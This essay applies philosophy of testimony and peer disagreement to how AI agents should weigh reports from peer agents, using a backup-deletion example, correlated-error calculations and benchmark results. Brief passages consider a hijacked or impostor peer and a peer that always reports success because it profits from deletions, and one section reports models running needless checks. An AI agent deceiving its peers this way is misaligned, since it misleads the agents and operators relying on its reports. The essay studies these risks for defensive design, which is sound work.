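Zagzebski imagines that your physician prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She answers that you may stop treating the physician as an authority, because you trust your belief about the pills more than your belief in the physician. Lackey objects that this is still weighing the advice, since you have to compare it with what you already know. Zagzebski's answer also doesn't protect people who keep trusting the authority. Preemption makes it rational for a churchgoer to believe his pastor's claim that women are morally inferior to men if he still regards the pastor as a moral authority.

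Grundmann defends preemption but rejects Zagzebski's answer. He argues that if the physician's word has removed all the weight from your own medical reasons, you cannot use those reasons to dismiss the physician. He compares this to learning that a red lamp is shining on some objects. However red they look, their appearance is no longer evidence that they are red, and it isn't evidence against what you learned about the lamp either. He allows you to reject an expert only for reasons from outside the expert's field. For example, you don't need medical knowledge to see that nobody could swallow 40,000 pills an hour.

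Grundmann accepts that this does not rule out every absurd statement, because some of them are true. If a rope tied tightly around the equator were lengthened by 12 metres, it would hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round (12 ÷ 2π). Most people expect it to stay almost on the ground, so they would be wrong to trust their sense of absurdity over a mathematician.

Now suppose the storage agent's peer, whose reports normally have a likelihood ratio of 199, says that it copied 40 terabytes in two seconds. Under strict preemption, the agent should believe the report. On Grundmann's version, whether it should depends on whether network speed belongs to the peer's field, which is unclear. If the agent instead weighs the report against a prior of one in a million for such a speed, it should put the probability that the report is true at about 0.0002. Weighing seems the better policy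 for agents, because the strange content of a message may be the only sign that an attacker has taken over an authenticated peer.

Weighing would also make an agent doubt the rope, but the agent can ask for the calculation and check it. Lackey thinks an expert should be able to answer such questions. In one of her cases, an oncologist tells a patient that he has cancer on the word of a competent colleague, without seeing any test results. The diagnosis is correct, but she can't explain or defend it. An orchestrator that passes on "The backup has completed" from a subagent is in the same position, so a receiving agent that doubts the message should question the subagent.

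Lackey also warns that someone who relies wholly on an authority stops collecting other evidence, and has little evidence left if the authority turns out to be a fraud. An agent can easily avoid this by saving its own readings even when it defers.

### Disagreement between equals

Lackey, following the philosopher Adam Elga, defines an epistemic peer as someone you consider as likely as yourself to be mistaken about a question. Elga and David Christensen hold that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each calculate an equal share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Apart from the disputed calculation, neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so each should become much less confident in their own answer.

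Thomas Kelly objects that this equal-weight view ignores how good the original reasoning was. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2. One peer reads it correctly, and the other misreads it and arrives at 0.8. Under the equal-weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly thinks the evidence still counts after the peers learn that they disagree, so the one who read it correctly should move less. The usual reply is that the one who misread it feels just as sure. Both points seem right, because Kelly is describing what the evidence supports, while his opponents are describing what a peer can do without knowing which of them made the mistake. Agents can often avoid the problem by redoing the calculation with a reliable tool.

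The equal-weight view also allows people to dismiss a peer's absurd claim. Grundmann gives a version of Christensen's extreme restaurant case, in which five friends share a bill of €242 and Paul says each owes €450. No share can be larger than the whole bill, and the others can know this without relying on anyone's division, so they can dismiss Paul's figure even if he is normally as good at arithmetic as they are.

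An agent can give a peer equal weight without averaging their estimates. Suppose two agents start at 0.5, examine different evidence, and each arrive at 0.8. Their average is 0.8, but their combined evidence gives odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. If both had read the same file in the same way, 0.8 would be correct.

Two AI agents are peers on a question if they are equally likely to get it wrong, given their abilities, their tools and what each has seen. They need not be similar models. A small model that can read the disk is more like an authority on whether a file exists than a peer of a larger model that cannot. Two copies of one model with the same inputs are peers. Disagreement between them shows that at least one has made a mistake, but they may also agree because both made the same mistake, since agents with equal error rates can still make the same errors.

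### Two reports with the same error

In the Bayesian example, one report of damage beyond repair, with a likelihood ratio of 9, raised the storage agent's belief from 0.1 to 0.5. A second, independent report raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 0.9. If the second agent is a copy that always makes the same errors as the first, its report leaves the probability at 0.5.

Most pairs of models fall between these cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

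p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)].

For two peers that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. If their errors on true claims are equally common and equally correlated, both will accept a true claim with probability 0.81 + 0.09ρ. The table shows what the storage agent should believe after both have reported the damage:

| Correlation between errors | Both report damage if it is real | Both report damage if it is not | Belief after both reports |
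|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 1% | 0.90 |
| 0.26 | 83% | 3% | 0.73 |
| 0.36 | 84% | 4% | 0.69 |
| 0.56 | 86% | 6% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.50 |

The middle rows use measured correlations. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found a correlation of 0.56 among three leading models that judged other models' answers. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families using probes, simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, the correlation averaged 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families.

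This difference hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. The rate fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with that kind of probe and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. Orchestrators that accept corrections more readily from another model family, as in TrustFork, therefore gain less protection than their designers might expect.

Based on the formula, a more accurate second opinion seems to help more than a more independent one. When each model has an error rate of 10 per cent and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 4.2 per cent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3 per cent, while halving one model's error rate reduces it to 2.9 per cent. However, accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes. If the better model also raised the correlation to 0.56, the rate would return to 4.2 per cent.

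*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different companies. Models can also be closely connected without their names showing it. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

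More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported similar results. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so anyone who could recognise the correct answer would nearly always have found it among the responses.

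Unanimous agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected from independent errors. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges at that correlation would never raise the figure above about 2.6. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared errors may have been sensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges on a different kind of task.

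*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the highest figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes everyone wrong at once, but this is also true of people, so it does not explain the gap.

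People seem to discount sources that share a background. In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) asked 100 participants how likely a stock market crash was within six months. The average answer was 0.29, and it rose to 0.65 after three economists had each predicted a crash. It then fell to 0.55 when participants imagined learning that all three had studied the same models at the same excellent school, and to 0.32 when the school was a bad one. The bad school also gave participants a reason to doubt the economists' competence. The fall after the good school is clearer evidence that people care about independence, since a good school should otherwise have made the economists more credible.

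An agent may form a belief and later discover that two of its sources run on the same model or read the same web page. It should then lower its confidence in that belief, in the extreme case from 0.9 to 0.5. To do this, it needs a record of where each belief came from.

Agents can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "smaller". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look as consistent as if both were right. An orchestrator could ask two peers separately whether the database is intact and whether it is damaged, but this would expose only peers that contradict themselves.

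### Belief, action and the price of a check

After the peer's report, the storage agent was 98.8% confident that the backup existed, under the assumptions of the Bayesian example. The same confidence can justify deleting the old volume at once or checking first, depending on the loss from a wrong deletion. If that loss is 1,000, the expected loss from deleting at once is about 0.012 × 1,000, or 12, so a perfect check that costs 5 is worth buying. If the loss is only 100, the expected loss is about 1.2, and the check is not worth it. The check breaks even at a loss of about 410.

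The agent can also leave the volume alone. If deleting it would save only 3 in storage fees and a mistake would cost 1,000, neither the deletion nor the check is worthwhile. With a possible loss of 1,000, a check that never raises a false alarm has to catch at least 41 per cent of missing backups to justify a price of 5. Checking a log written by the peer might catch none of them if the peer is the problem.

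A check is worthless if no result could change what the agent does. For instance, if company rules require the agent to keep the volume for another month, checking the backup today is useful only if a failed check would lead somebody to repair the backup.

Chu and Huang built 324 scenarios that measure this kind of decision. Across seven models, average accuracy ranged from 80.9 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

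In one scenario, an agent has three jobs to assign, first one of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a guaranteed backup. There is a 70 per cent chance that the partner is good at type X. A good partner succeeds at type X jobs 90 per cent of the time, and a bad one 30 per cent. If the agent delegates the first job and the partner succeeds, the chance that the partner is good rises to 87.5 per cent. A software update then has a 40 per cent chance of resetting the partner's ability at random, which lowers the figure to 72.5 per cent. This gives the partner a 73.5 per cent chance of succeeding at the last job. Failure would cost 12, so the expected loss from delegating is 3.18, and the agent should delegate because the guarantee costs 3.50. If the partner had failed the first job, the expected loss would be 5.88, and the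 agent should buy the guarantee. The result of the type Y job doesn't affect the decision in either case.

Most of the models ran too many tests. In the 32 scenarios where it was best not to test either partner at the start, the seven models ran 108 unnecessary tests in 224 opportunities. For 61 of these tests, no result could have improved a later decision. In another 42 scenarios, a test was worthwhile, and the models skipped it in only 21 of 294 opportunities.

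All but one of the unnecessary tests were of the partner that was certain to stay. These tests cost more than the information was worth, even though what the agent learned about that partner would remain useful. Models also bought too much protection when choosing contracts. The best choice was to keep an ordinary contract after a partner had done well under it, and to switch to one that rewarded performance after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after the success and an even more expensive guarantee after the failure. They were right to choose more protection after the failure than after the success, but they chose too much both times.

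Such caution is easier to defend outside the benchmark. Chu and Huang's models were told exactly how much harm a failure would do, while a real agent may badly underestimate the damage from a wrong deletion. Each model also ran each scenario only once, so the results do not show how much its choices vary from run to run. Still, an agent that checks everything loses much of the benefit of delegation, and checks that cannot change a decision do not make it safer.

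### Five conditions for deference

These calculations give a rule for acting on a peer's word. Let p be the agent's probability that the report is true, given everything it knows, L the loss if it acts and the report is false, and c the price of a check that would reveal this. The agent can act without checking if acting is better than doing nothing and

(1 − p) × L < c.

An agent can reasonably defer to an authenticated peer when the peer's claim is very likely to be true, or when the agent could tolerate or reverse the loss if the claim were false. The peer's report can make the claim much more likely only if the message is genuine, the peer is competent on the subject, its aims are compatible with the agent's, and its errors are independent of the agent's other evidence.

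The table starts from a case that meets all five. A wrong deletion costs 100, a check costs 5, and the agent's prior that the backup has completed is 0.9. Each later row drops one condition and keeps the others:

| Condition dropped | What is different | Belief in the backup | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.988 | 1.2 |
| Genuine message | There is an even chance that an impostor who wants the deletion sent it | 0.94 | 6.0 |
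| Relevant competence | The peer is new to this kind of database and has a 10 per cent chance of being reliable on it | 0.92 | 8.3 |
| Compatible aims | The peer's owner earns a fee for every deletion, so the peer always reports success | 0.90 | 10 |
| Independence | The peer only repeats the status page that gave the agent its prior | 0.90 | 10 |
| Tolerable loss | A wrong deletion costs 1,000 | 0.988 | 12 |

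In every row except the first, the expected loss is higher than the cost of the check, so the agent should not simply defer. Authentication shows only whether the message is genuine, so a valid signature would not change the last four rows.

The conditions can partly make up for each other. An agent can accept a less competent peer if a mistake would do almost no harm. But competence cannot make up for hostile aims, because a skilled liar knows which claims the agent cannot check. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises this kind of objection to Zagzebski's view. The aims need to be compatible only on the question at hand. If the peer that profits from deletions reports that the backup has failed, the agent has good reason to believe it.

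Independence matters when the agent counts the peer's report as additional evidence. An agent with no other evidence can defer to a single good source, as you might to the only thermometer in a room. An agent can also defer to a peer that has seen all the agent's evidence and judges that evidence better, as in Grundmann's argument, but it would be a mistake to treat that peer's agreement as a second confirmation.

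Reducing the loss may be easier than raising the probability. Suppose the agent disconnects the old volume for a week before deleting it, and having to reconnect it after a mistake would be a loss of 50. The expected loss from disconnecting it on the peer's word is about 0.6, well below the loss from running the check. This helps only if somebody would notice a missing backup within the week, so the agent might have to schedule a test of the new copy before deleting the old volume.

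The same rule allows an agent to act on a report it only half believes. If the storage agent thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the database is damaged beyond repair, it should not overwrite the database on the peer's word, since a mistake could destroy healthy data. But it can immediately postpone deleting the old volume. If the report is false, the company pays for a little more storage, and if it is true, the old volume may hold the last good copy.
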